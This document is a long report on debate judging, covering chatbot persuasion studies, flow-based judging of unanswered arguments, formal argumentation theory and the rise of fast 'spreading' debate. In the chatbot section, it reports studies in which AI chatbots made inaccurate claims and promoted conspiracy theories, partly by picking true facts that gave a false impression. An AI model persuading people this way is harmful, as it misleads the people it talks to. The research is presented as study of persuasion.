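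| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The falsehoods themselves may not be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one model was no more persuasive when told to make things up than when told to use facts. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction to make things up raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The errors may just result from having to produce many facts quickly.

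Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 human debaters for a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and newer AI models moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

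The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Formal debates impose a similar limit by giving both sides the same number of minutes.

Listeners in that study were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the speaker had "lied or made things up". Across 13 types of speaker, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This is worrying for debates scored by audience vote, because a speaker who checks facts carefully will probably make fewer claims.

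### How far the chatbot results apply

Whether making more claims helps is less clear. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had chatbots argue against conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by 10.9 points on average, but by only 3.8 when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, so facts clearly mattered. When told to keep their replies short, the chatbots used half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. If each claim moved belief by 0.3 points, the rate for political opinions in the British experiments, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, belief fell by 13.8 points, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the short replies reduced the effect by even two points. The British rate may not apply to conspiracy theories, but past some point the choice of facts may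 matter more than the number.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) partly repeats the British design, with the same instructions and 60 of the same issues. It reports 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier work, probably because the chatbot was newer. It also reports that chatbots are less persuasive when they disclose that they are trying to persuade, but Costello and colleagues found no detectable effect of such a warning. Debate audiences always know that the speakers want to persuade them, so their votes already reflect any such effect.

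A more basic objection is that people in these experiments are paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 Americans used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. With some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. After eight weeks their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36. Much of the difference arose because basic income never came up for 40% of the first group. The objection is serious for forecasts about elections but matters less for debates, where people have come to hear an argument about the motion.

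The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human speakers. Changed opinions don't reliably lead to action either. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the approaches that moved opinions most were not the ones that got people to do things such as sign a petition. A vote taken minutes after the closing speeches doesn't measure whether opinions stay changed or whether people act on them.

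### Changing minds and giving good reasons

The Intelligence Squared studies measure whether speakers changed minds. The studies' only evidence on whether the speakers gave good reasons is some readers' opinions. The chatbot studies add fact-checking, which can show that a claim is true but not that it supports the conclusion.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were rated false in checks. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84. This is a reason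 for caution about the human readers in the debate study, since people can be persuaded by an argument, and sincerely rate it as strong, when its conclusion is false.

Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, while arguing against them still worked about as well as before. So the side arguing for the truth can have an advantage if somebody enforces accuracy. But the chatbot still raised belief a little by picking true facts that gave a false impression. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately could pass nearly all of them and miss what was wrong with the argument.

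Unlike debaters, the speakers in these conversations had no opponent. In the first experiment, after the chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. That is encouraging for debate, but the rebuttal had the unusual advantages of coming last and of addressing people whom the researchers had told that the first chatbot had misled them.

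## Deciding by answered and unanswered arguments

In much of American school and college debate, judges decide the winner from notes that debaters call the flow, in which they write down each argument and check whether anybody answered it. Trained judges therefore often remember an unanswered argument that few people in an audience would recall by the end. Such an argument can win the debate even if nobody in the room found it persuasive.

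### Keeping a flow

The National Speech & Debate Association's *Big Questions Judge Training* teaches new judges to use a separate sheet for each side's case and a different colour of pen for each side. They write the first speech's arguments down the left-hand margin in a few words each, because people talk faster than they can write.

Each later speech gets a new column. When a debater answers an argument, the judge writes the answer directly to its right. If nobody answers it, the judge leaves the space blank. If the side that made the argument then repeats it, the judge draws an arrow across to the new column. Debaters keep flows too. *Flowing a Debate*, a chapter in an open textbook, advises them to leave gaps between the arguments in the first column, since the other side may attack each one in several ways.

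A good flow records each claim, the reason for it and its consequence. In P1, Pro claims that the air will be cleaner because there will be fewer exhausts, and the consequence might be less asthma. If Con replies that most of the pollution comes from a power station, that attacks the reason but not the consequence, since dirty air may still cause asthma.

Suppose each side in the car-ban debate speaks twice, with Con speaking last. With both sheets combined, the flow might look like this:

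| | Pro's first speech | Con's first speech | Pro's last speech | Con's last speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Cleaner air: fewer exhausts, so less asthma | Most pollution comes from the power station | | |
| P2 | Fewer road deaths: fewer cars, so fewer collisions | Nearly all the deaths happen on the ring road | | |
| P3 | More trade for shops | Shoppers will drive to the retail park | | |
| P4 | Quieter streets | | → Outweighs Con's case | |
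| P5 | Lower repair bills | | → Outweighs Con's case | |
| C1 | | Disabled and suburban residents can't reach the hospital, so they miss treatment | They can take the bus | → Repeated |

The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, explains how to decide a debate from these notes. A side has to repeat an argument in each of its later speeches, and the judge disregards any argument missing from the final speeches. Pro's last speech left out P1, P2 and P3, so they no longer count, however good they were.

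Con never answered P4 or P5, so the judge treats both as true, even if the judge disagrees with them. Con can't wait until its last speech to answer them, because debaters should answer an argument at the first opportunity.

C1 is harder to judge. Under the handout's rules, an argument remains valid if the other side responded to it poorly, which would save C1. But a side that repeats an argument should also address the replies to it, and Con said nothing about the bus, so a strict judge could throw C1 out.

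If C1 survives, the judge has to compare it with P4 and P5. Dropping an argument loses only that argument, and having more arguments doesn't win the debate. Each side should explain why its surviving arguments matter more, which debaters call weighing. The judge should follow that weighing where possible. Only Pro weighed the arguments, so Pro probably wins.

Still, by not answering, Con concedes only that the streets will be quieter and the repair bills lower. Pro asserted that these benefits matter more than access to a hospital but gave no reason. According to the handout, a team should prove that its arguments outweigh the other side's, so a judge could vote for Con on this flow without breaking any of the rules.

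### Why silence counts as agreement

Judges treat an unanswered argument as true mainly to be fair to the side that made it. If the judge thinks of an objection to P4 and counts it for Con, Pro never gets to reply, even though it might have had a good answer. Pro would also be unable to reply if Con could save its best objection for the final speech. For similar reasons, training slides from NFHS, the national federation of American high school activity associations, bar new arguments from the closing speeches, but debaters may still add new evidence for earlier ones.

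A writer on the coaching blog Ethos Debate thinks judges should not intervene when an experienced team uses a dubious argument against beginners who don't know how to object. The writer calls the tactic shameful but argues that beginners whom judges rescue have no incentive to learn how to defend themselves.

None of this makes P4 more likely to be true. Con may have had no answer, in which case its silence is some evidence for P4. Or Con may have forgotten, or decided to spend the time on road deaths instead. The flow has the same blank space in each case. The rule is a convention for running a fair contest, and a judge can follow it without believing the unanswered arguments.

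The convention also changes what debaters say. The NFHS slides advise the last speaker for the motion to claim every position that the other side no longer contests. Pro did this in the car-ban debate. It gave up its two developed arguments, cleaner air and fewer road deaths, and ended on two arguments it had made in one sentence each. Pro may well have had a sensible reply about the power station, but defending P1 would have been riskier than pointing out that the other side had not answered those two arguments.

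### The judge as a blank slate

Judges who decide from the flow often aim to be a *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". They try to set aside their opinions of the motion, make no arguments for either side, and let the debaters settle even the standards for judging. The 2013 article *the miracle ballot*, in Rostrum, the magazine of America's National Forensic League, describes this as what coaches expect of every judge. Corbit (2017), in *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, calls it a cornerstone for many college judges.

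A debater can use this freedom to propose a new scoring rule during a debate. Alfred Snider, a debate coach at the University of Vermont, gives examples in McGee's *Twenty Years of Gaming* (2003), a collection of essays on debate as a game. One team might ask for the win because the other used racist or sexist language, whatever the merits of the policy being debated. Another might perform poetry or music and ask the judge to compare the two teams' performances. Snider welcomed such proposals because they let debate adapt to its participants' interests.

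Con could have used a milder version by arguing in its first speech that the judge should decide by the effect on the people with the fewest alternatives. If Pro had not answered this, a blank-slate judge would have adopted the standard, and C1 would probably have decided the debate.

The case for blank-slate judging is strongest where debaters don't choose their sides. A student who has to defend a car ban shouldn't lose because the judge drives to work. *High school debate's decline* (Jacobs, 2023) summarises a complaint by James Fishback, a debate coach, that students now have to agree with their judges' political biases to win. That is one coach's view, and Scott found no significant effect of opinion among the Nebraska coaches of 1951. Still, debaters can check a flow, which they can't do with a judge's private reasons.

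By the 1980s, some debate scholars thought judges had taken the ideal too far. They objected that judges who took their standards from the debaters could no longer act as critics. If Con never calls P4 trivial, a blank-slate judge votes as though it were a serious point, while a critic could call it trivial without Con's help.

One answer is for the judge to vote for Pro and write on the ballot that P4 was weak. That preserves the criticism, but debaters who want to win will care more about the vote. Corbit similarly complains that letting debaters set the standards rewards gamesmanship and discourages research into the topic. Corbit's case study covers a single debate, a 2014 college championship final, so it can show what the judges rewarded there but not whether students would have reasoned better under another rule.

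It is also doubtful that anyone can judge as a blank slate. Jim Hanson notes in *Adapting Is Cueing Judges' Reconstructions of Debates* that judges at the National Debate Tournament, a college championship, often spend an hour or more piecing a debate together before they decide. He thinks blank-slate judges do this too, using dropped arguments and the debaters' proposed standards as cues.

Judges sometimes have to compare the arguments themselves because the debaters haven't. Asafu-Adjaye (2021), in *The Tabula Rasa Myth*, complains that Lincoln-Douglas debaters stress the arguments they are winning without comparing them with the ones they are losing. Judges then give decisions that assume a comparison nobody made. If neither side had compared quiet streets with missed hospital treatment, the judge would have had to do so, relying on little besides personal values.

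Judges who try too hard to avoid this can introduce a different bias. *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay about Public Forum debate, argues that judges have become so afraid of intervening that they avoid evaluating competing reasons at all. In practice, this favours whichever side makes the most arguments, even if some are little more than "a sentence fragment". A judge who required every argument to have a reason and a consequence would not have counted P4, so Con would not have needed to answer it.

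Daniel Schut's *Judging Debates* proposes a middle course. Schut doesn't think judges can fault a side for failing to dispute every claim when its opponents talk a lot of nonsense. Judges may use common knowledge, but only what they can reasonably expect the debaters to share, which is probably less than judges think. They can also consider how well a side developed an argument, even if nobody attacked it. A judge following this approach would give P4 much less weight and wouldn't need an opinion about traffic noise.

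### Four ways to count rebuttals

"Counting rebuttals" could mean at least four rules, and they don't all give the same winner in the car-ban debate.

The simplest rule counts how many arguments each side answered. If Con answered three and Pro answered one, Con wins, even if Con made only one argument and so gave Pro only one to answer. Under this rule, a side does best by making few arguments and splitting each of its replies into several small ones.

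Coverage corrects for the number of arguments each side faced. Con answered three of Pro's five arguments, or 60%, and Pro answered Con's only argument, or 100%, so Pro wins. Scoring by coverage gives each side a reason to make more arguments than its opponent can answer. If Con had added a one-sentence argument, say about parking revenue, and Pro had overlooked it, Pro's coverage would have fallen to 50% and Con would have won.

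The dropped-argument rule decides a debate by which arguments went unanswered, not by the totals. Con left P4 and P5 unanswered and has no unanswered arguments of its own to match them, so Pro wins. A side with full coverage has dropped nothing, but a single gap matters much more under this rule than under the coverage rule. A side that answers nine of ten arguments has 90% coverage but can still lose if the other side builds its last speech around the tenth.

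The fourth rule scores the quality of each rebuttal. Suppose a judge marks each reply out of ten for how much it weakens the argument it answers. Each of Con's good answers gets an 8, Pro's sentence about the bus gets a 2, and every missing answer gets a 0. Con averages 4.8 across Pro's five arguments and Pro averages 2, so Con wins.

| Rule | Pro | Con | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rebuttals | 1 | 3 | Con |
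| Coverage | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | Pro |
| Dropped arguments | Two of its arguments stand unanswered | None of its arguments stands unanswered | Pro |
| Average quality of rebuttals | 2 out of 10 | 4.8 out of 10 | Con |

Only the fourth rule scores the quality of replies, so it is arguably the best measure of reasoning, but it also depends most on the judge. Another judge might know that the city runs an accessible bus to the hospital and give Pro's reply a 6, which would make Pro the winner. The first two rules only partly avoid this problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as a separate argument and whether a remark answers it.

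### What real ballots ask for

Tournament organisers combine these rules in different ways. The *General Debate Judge Guide* comes closest to the dropped-argument rule, though its judges must also consider weighing.

The Reagan Foundation's ballot for school debates comes closer to scoring coverage. Judges give 1 to 5 points for rebuttals. A debater who addresses none of the opponent's main arguments gets 1, one who addresses only some gets 3, and one who addresses most gets 4. A 5 requires answering all of them successfully, so quality counts as well. Con would get a 4, or a 5 if the judge regards only P1 and P2 as main arguments. Pro's sentence about the bus would probably earn a 2 as a minimal response.

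Con's lead of two or three points wouldn't settle the debate, because rebuttal is only one of five equally weighted categories and the highest total wins. The others are persuasiveness, knowledge of the topic, organisation and clarity, and "likeness to Ronald Reagan", which covers humour, storytelling, charisma and civility. Pro could make up the whole deficit by being funnier. The judges, who play an average American voter, also take points off for debate jargon. Pro could therefore lose points for saying that Con "dropped" P4, which would be its best line under the dropped-argument rule.

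NCFCA's *Debate Judge Prep Information*, written for volunteer judges in an American Christian league, warns them not to expect an answer to every argument, because debaters have limited time and must choose. It says that ignoring an argument outweighed by a more important one "should not necessarily be considered a losing move". Con's silence on P4 and P5 looks reasonable by that standard, provided the judge agrees that access to the hospital matters more.

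NCFCA judges can also apply what the league calls a filter of common sense. They shouldn't credit debaters with arguments they didn't make, or dismiss an argument only because they disagree with it. They vote for whichever side persuaded them more, so the flow serves as a memory aid, and a judge can give little weight to a two-sentence argument even if the other side never answered it.

### Dung's formal version

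Computer scientists have a formal theory of which arguments remain acceptable after an exchange. Dung (1995) introduced it in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, starting from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for the lack of negotiations, because it doesn't recognise the first's government. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist government. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins, even without showing that the charge of terrorism is true, because that charge defeats the second speaker's reply and so restores the original accusation.

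Dung represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. What the arguments say plays no further part. A set of arguments S defends an argument A if some member of S attacks each argument that attacks A. The function F collects everything that S defends:

F(S) = {A : S defends A}

For any finite set of arguments, we can start with the empty set, ∅, and apply F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The result is what Dung calls the grounded extension, the arguments that even a very sceptical reasoner should accept. In *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) describe the same procedure more plainly as accepting every argument that nothing attacks, removing the arguments that those attack, and repeating. With n arguments, this takes at most n steps.

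In the car-ban debate, call Con's three answers R1, R2 and R3, and call Pro's sentence about the bus B. R1 attacks P1, R2 attacks P2, R3 attacks P3 and B attacks C1. Nothing attacks the other arguments, so the first step gives

F(∅) = {P4, P5, R1, R2, R3, B}

A second step adds nothing. P4 and P5 are the weakest arguments in the debate, but they survive because an argument that nothing attacks always survives. C1 fails because Con never answered the sentence about the bus.

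Suppose Con had used its last speech to point out that many of these residents can't board a bus. This argument, D, attacks B, and nothing attacks D.

F(∅) = {P4, P5, R1, R2, R3, D}

F(F(∅)) = {P4, P5, R1, R2, R3, D, C1}

In the first step, D replaces B. In the second, C1 is restored because D has answered its only attacker. A judge does the same with a flow when a debater repeats an argument and answers the objection to it.

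*Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) notes that there is always exactly one grounded extension, so two judges who agree about the arguments and the attacks must agree about which arguments survive. But they can easily disagree about the attacks. A judge who thinks that "they can take the bus" misses the point of an argument about disabled people might not count it as an attack, and then C1 would survive without Con having to defend it. The quality of a reply matters only when a judge decides whether it counts as an attack, before the calculation begins.

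The calculation doesn't determine a winner either. If P4, P5 and C1 all survive, somebody still has to weigh them. If each side claims that its own surviving arguments matter more, the two claims attack each other, and unless something else attacks one of them, the grounded extension contains neither. A sceptical reasoner can leave such a conflict unresolved, but a debate judge has to pick a side. Dung gives a similar example about Richard Nixon, who was probably a pacifist given that he was a Quaker, but probably not given that he was a Republican.

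### Putting numbers on dropped arguments

A judge could treat each reply as making an argument less likely to be true, rather than accepting or rejecting the argument outright. Codects' *Continuing Modeling the Debate Flow*, a post on a policy debater's blog, describes a computer model that does this. When a side answers an argument, the model multiplies the argument's probability by 0.55. When a side leaves an argument unanswered, the model raises its probability to 0.92. The probability stays below 1 because the side that benefits may fail to repeat the argument properly.

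These numbers are the author's assumptions, and the post gives no data to support them, but they illustrate what such a rule would imply. Suppose C1, P4 and P5 all start at 0.65, a figure from an example in the post. P4 and P5 rise to 0.92 each, while C1 falls to 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.36. If the judge multiplies each argument's probability by its importance and adds up the results, C1 has to matter more than five times as much as P4 or P5 to outweigh the two together.

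The sentence about the bus accounts for most of this result. If Pro had ignored C1, C1 would also have risen to 0.92, and it would have needed to matter only a little more than twice as much. The model deducts the same amount for a hopeless reply as for a devastating one, so debaters have a strong reason to answer every argument, even poorly.

The author tried the model on a debate about restoring collective bargaining rights to federal workers. Each side left two of the other's arguments unanswered. The side in favor won by 93.57 points to 39.96 because the author had rated the two arguments its opponents left unanswered, on the exploitation of workers and on democratic participation, as much more important. This fits the advice in the *General Debate Judge Guide* that leaving an argument unanswered doesn't lose the debate by itself. But the result is hardly independent support for that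 advice, since it follows from the author's own ratings.

The author acknowledges that the model leaves out delivery and includes only two types of judge, who differ in how strictly they treat drops and in which kinds of argument they favour. The author trusts it more to show which dropped argument hurt a side most than to predict who won. Researchers could test whether 0.55 and 0.92 are roughly right by giving judges two versions of the same debate, one with a particular reply and one without, and comparing their votes.

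## Speed, short arguments and the cost of leaving a point unanswered

When judges treat every unanswered argument as true, a debater gains by making more arguments than the other side has time to answer. Pro's two unanswered sentences in the car-ban debate could be enough to win it, which gives debaters a reason to prepare more sentences like them and say them faster.

### A simple model of speaking time

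The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Each side has one speech of T seconds. It takes a seconds to make an argument and r seconds to answer one. If the first speaker only makes arguments and the second only answers them, then

arguments made = T/a

arguments answered = T/r at most

If both speeches last T and answering an argument takes longer than making it (r > a), the second speaker runs out of time and drops at least T/a − T/r arguments. Answering often takes longer because the speaker has to identify the argument, say what is wrong with it and explain why. Pro can say in three seconds that a car ban would cut the city's road repair bills. Con needs longer to explain that heavy lorries do most of the damage and that the ban doesn't cover them.

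| Case | Seconds to make | Seconds to answer | Made | Answered at most | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-minute speeches (T = 480) | 15 | 30 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Both sides speak twice as fast | 7.5 | 15 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Judges accept only complete arguments | 40 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Doubling both speakers' speed doubles the number of dropped arguments. In the last case, both sides speak at the original speed, but an argument counts only if it includes a reason and a consequence, so each one takes 40 seconds to make. The second speaker can then answer all 12 arguments with two minutes left over.

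The second speaker can answer a fraction a/r of the arguments. Speed cancels out of that fraction, so half the arguments go unanswered at either speed. The gap arises because the arguments are short, and speed then increases the number left unanswered. That number still matters if a single dropped argument can decide the debate.

The model leaves out grouping, the choice of which points to answer, and differences in speech length. Coaches teach debaters who face a faster team to group similar arguments and answer them together. If the 32 arguments fall into eight groups of four and each group gets one 30-second answer, the second speaker needs only four minutes. Debaters can also safely ignore an argument they consider trivial if the judge agrees. Speeches often differ in length too, and a speaker with four minutes to answer an eight-minute speech could answer only eight of the 32 arguments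 one by one.

The assumption that an answer takes longer than an argument is also weak. A judge who accepts a three-second assertion as an argument could also accept a three-second denial as an answer. If judges did so, short arguments would bring much less advantage.

### How fast debaters speak

In debate, "spreading" means speaking very fast to fit in more arguments than the other side can answer. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020), a post on a debate blog, traces the familiar complaints about speed to "Delivery in Debate", a 1918 article by Charles Lindsley of the University of Minnesota.

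The best measurements of speaking speed come from final rounds of the college National Debate Tournament. Kent Colbert and William Southworth found that finalists averaged about 200 words per minute in 1968 and 270 in 1980, according to *Spreading the sonic color line in American policy debate* (2021). Colbert later found an average of around 300 for 1985. Southworth, in *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, writes that debaters already exceeded 200 words per minute in 1949 and had reached 318 by 1990.

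These figures suggest that speeds changed little between 1949 and 1968, then rose by about half in the next 17 years. They come from some of the best teams in the country, so they don't show how fast an ordinary college debater spoke. Figures for later years are less precise. Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, writes in *Easy Listening* (Sounding Out!, 2012) that successful debaters sometimes reach 400 words per minute, and puts the limit for passive comprehension at about 210.

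In the model, going from 200 to 300 words per minute would raise the number of dropped arguments from 16 to 24 if arguments and answers kept the same number of words. But debaters also seem to have fit more into the same number of words. At the 1969 championship, Southworth heard Harvard read 32 quotations and Houston 30, and he remembers thinking it was a big, fast debate. In the 1984 final, the two teams read 192. The number of quotations tripled while speed rose by only about half, so either the quotations became shorter or they replaced some of the explanation.

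Southworth suspects that judges encouraged this. When Southworth was a debater, judges never read the evidence after a debate. By 1975 nearly all did, and when tournaments began letting teams state which judges they preferred, teams favoured the ones who read. A speaker whose judge will read a quotation later has less reason to make it clear the first time. *Spreading the sonic color line* instead points to debaters' growing view of debate as a game, and to rules that gave them set preparation time between speeches. These explanations are compatible and would be hard to separate now.

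Whether speaking faster than your opponents wins debates is less clear. Researchers tested whether tournament success was associated with fast speech, large amounts of evidence or jargon, and found no support for any of the three. But if everyone at a tournament is already fast, the remaining differences in speed may not matter much, and a slow team could still do badly.

### How Lincoln-Douglas and Public Forum sped up

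American organisers have twice created a new format partly to get away from this style. Lincoln-Douglas debate first appeared at the national high school tournament in 1979, according to a timeline from the National Speech & Debate Association. A veteran coach's blog post, *In which we honor Ted Turner Debate* (2026), repeats a story about its origin as hearsay. Executives from Phillips 66, the oil company that sponsored the tournament, sat in on a policy debate, couldn't follow it, and asked for something their people could understand. The coach places the visit "around 1980", which is slightly too late.

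Debates about values needed less evidence, so debaters had less reason to hurry, but these debates sped up too. In *Speed in L/D*, McCrady, a Maryland coach, describes watching a debater from Virginia win at a district tournament with a case delivered at over 200 words per minute. Her opponent spoke at little more than half that rate and tried hard to answer every argument. McCrady assumed that the judge thought the opponent hadn't covered enough, but he was in the audience and doesn't report the judge's reasons.

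The speed that policy finalists had reached by 1949 alarmed McCrady. It was probably slow enough for most people to follow, but he thought taking notes would be almost impossible. He says speed lets a debater make five or six main arguments instead of three, which forces the opponent to speed up too. He also describes judges who can't follow a fast speaker themselves but still give the speaker credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage.

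By the early 2000s, critics within Lincoln-Douglas debate complained about much more than speed. Some debaters read lists of trivial objections that their coaches had written, hoping the other side would run out of time and leave one unanswered. Others tried to win on disputed definitions or the conventions of debate itself, without giving a reason to think the motion true or false. The critics blamed the college students whom schools hired as judges, former debaters who had come to enjoy this kind of argument.

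The League tried again in 2002. Snider's *Rostrum Library*, an index to the League's magazine, lists an article from that November announcing a "new debate event". The event, now called Public Forum, was first known as Controversy or Ted Turner Debate, after the founder of CNN. Durkee (2003) quotes its stated purpose as "Promoting audience and media centered debate." The same veteran coach, in *In which we go on a bit* (2026), explains how the League hoped to keep it accessible. The motion changed every month, so teams couldn't build huge files of evidence. The League also barred the experienced college-age judges and used parents and other community members, who wouldn't vote for a speech they couldn't follow.

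Tournaments later dropped the ban on expert judges. The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020) reported that Lincoln-Douglas was often as fast as policy debate, and that many Public Forum debates were too. In The Stuyvesant Spectator's *The Devolution of Debate*, a student counted 325 words per minute from one team in a Public Forum quarterfinal at Princeton on student loan forgiveness. The fast team argued that the student's team should lose because it hadn't posted its speeches on a website 30 minutes before the debate, and two of the three judges voted for the fast team.

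The veteran coach nevertheless thinks that parent judges have kept most Public Forum debates slower. Both reports can be true, because at one tournament a team may speak before an expert college debater and then before a parent who has never judged. The coach says that teams adjust, and use all their technical skill when the judge is a college student who knows the latest styles. The motion and speech lengths are the same in both debates, so what the judge will accept seems to matter more than the format.

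### Judges who finish the argument

Bryce Piotrowski, who directs a school debate programme, wrote *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* about the effect of this style on Public Forum. The essay begins with an imaginary team that claims, without evidence, that data centres will use so much water that they destroy the environment and cause human extinction. The team's opponents never answer the claim, but they are winning the rest of the debate.

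Piotrowski imagines a debate in which one team argues that data centers lead to extinction and its opponents don't answer. A judge who would vote for the opponents has already decided that some unanswered arguments don't count. For judges who would vote for the first team, Piotrowski shortens the argument step by step until only "Data centers → extinction!" is left. At some point every reasonable judge will stop treating it as an argument. Judges also refuse to count new arguments late in a debate, and penalise debaters who won't show their evidence to the other side. Piotrowski concludes that all judges intervene, and that they really disagree about when they should.

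This is convincing, but a judge who accepts that there must be a minimum standard could still set it very low to avoid rejecting arguments that other people would understand.

Piotrowski's main example is a case that a successful team read at the 2026 Tournament of Champions, a national high school competition. The team argued that withdrawing American forces from Europe would embolden Russia. Much of the case consisted of fragments such as "Increased artillery 17-fold", with no explanation of why more artillery would make Russia ready to start a catastrophic war. To support the claim that Congress would say no, the team read only that a Republican senator had spoken in defence of NATO. Piotrowski criticises the team for not turning these claims into good arguments, but doesn't say that the claims are false or that nobody could do it.

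According to Piotrowski, judges often fill in the missing parts of a speaker's argument. Some read the parts of a quoted article that the speaker skipped, or use their own knowledge of the topic to connect the fragments. Others wait to see whether a later speech gives the missing reason, then treat the argument as if it had always been complete. Piotrowski imagines such judges saying, "I'm not sure what this argument means but it's dropped".

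Opponents who spend time pointing out that an argument is incomplete get little credit for it, because judges tell them there is still a risk that the argument is right. If Piotrowski is right about this, judges are more lenient toward short arguments than short answers. A debater can make an argument in a few words, but an opponent can't defeat it just by saying briefly that no reason was given. In the model, this makes *a* small and keeps *r* large.

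Piotrowski proposes that an argument should count only if the judge can explain its claim, reason and consequence back to the debaters without adding reasoning they didn't give. If the reason first appears near the end of the debate, the judge should treat it as a new argument and ignore it. Judges should also rely on what they hear and not open the written copy of a speech to fill in what they missed.

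The test would exclude Pro's bare claim about quieter streets. But if Pro had said that fewer engines would mean less noise at night, so residents would sleep better, the argument would pass. That takes about five seconds to say, not 40. Requiring complete arguments excludes fragments, but it may reduce the number of arguments much less than the model suggests.

The test's result also depends on the judge. A judge who knows a lot about NATO may supply a missing step without noticing, while one who knows nothing about it may fail to follow a complete argument. Piotrowski relies on experience and one striking case, and does not count how often judges complete arguments for debaters.

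Piotrowski doesn't think Public Forum has got worse in every way. Evidence is generally better than it was, and the best debaters of 2016 would struggle to reach the elimination rounds of a major tournament today. Piotrowski credits judges with these improvements too, since debaters do whatever wins votes.

### The case for fast debate

Robert Rowland, a communication professor at the University of Kansas who won the college championship in 1976, defends speed in the Lawrence Journal-World's *In debate, it's good to have a lot to say* (2006). He writes that debaters talk fast because they have a lot to say, and that beating Harvard takes strong positions and plenty of evidence. He compares them to doctors in an emergency, who don't explain their orders in long paragraphs. He sees little danger of debaters picking up a bad habit, because they speak normally elsewhere.

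An eight-minute speech holds 1,600 words at 200 words per minute and 2,400 at 300. A side can use the extra 800 words to raise more objections or to support the ones it has. Debaters also have to research enough material to fill that time, and Eckstein compares what teams collect in a year to the research for a master's thesis. *Spreading the sonic color line* reports that defenders of speed also argue that it forces students to decide quickly which replies are best and which points they can safely concede.

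Eckstein is less sure that this teaches people to recognise good evidence. In a fast debate nobody has time to assess the credibility of every source, so debaters value evidence by how much it helps them win. In the 2012 college final, on American support for democracy in the Middle East, one team argued that giving aid to countries such as Tunisia would use up political support that President Obama needed to pass a trade bill, and that without the bill there would be a nuclear war with Russia. If the other side had failed to answer, the judges would have had to accept that the aid would lead to human extinction.

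Supporters of the plan could have defeated this argument by showing that Obama had no political support to lose. Debaters who expect such arguments learn to find the weakest step in a long chain. So fast debate tests more ideas, but it also partly tests whether debaters remember to reply.

Strict flow judging also leaves less room for a judge's prejudice, because the judge has to point to particular arguments. People who can't follow the arguments may react to the speaker instead. *Spreading the sonic color line* compares press comments on two college teams that both spoke very fast. Commentators likened an all-white team from Las Vegas to lawyers and chess players. When an all-Black team from Towson University won a national championship in 2014, commentators called its speeches gibberish and madness.

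The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the debaters sounded. The Las Vegas team defended a policy on Yemen, while the Towson debaters had made arguments about race and gender and had just won a national final, which attracted hostile political writers. But some of the comments were openly racist, so it is reasonable to worry about untrained listeners judging speech they can't understand. Trained judges can be prejudiced too, and a judge who dislikes a speaker can still decide that a reply was too weak to count.

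### Remedies and what they cost

Lay judges are the cheapest way to slow debates down. Schools don't have to pay parents, and debaters who want to win have to make sense to them. But debaters then can't rely on difficult arguments, even when those are the best ones, and some of the strongest Public Forum teams dislike parent judges for this reason. Lay judges may also still favor the side that makes more claims. In the British chatbot experiments, people with no debate training found conversations with more factual claims more persuasive. Some tournaments have used mixed panels. In the early 2000s, California's state championship put four coaches and three lay judges on its final panels, so teams had to be clear to outsiders without ignoring the technical arguments.

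Organisers can also limit speed directly. The University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events* includes a rule for college Lincoln-Douglas that encourages judges to warn debaters who speak too fast. If a debater doesn't slow down, the rule strongly encourages the judge to give them a loss, even if they had otherwise won. If both debaters ignore a warning, both can lose.

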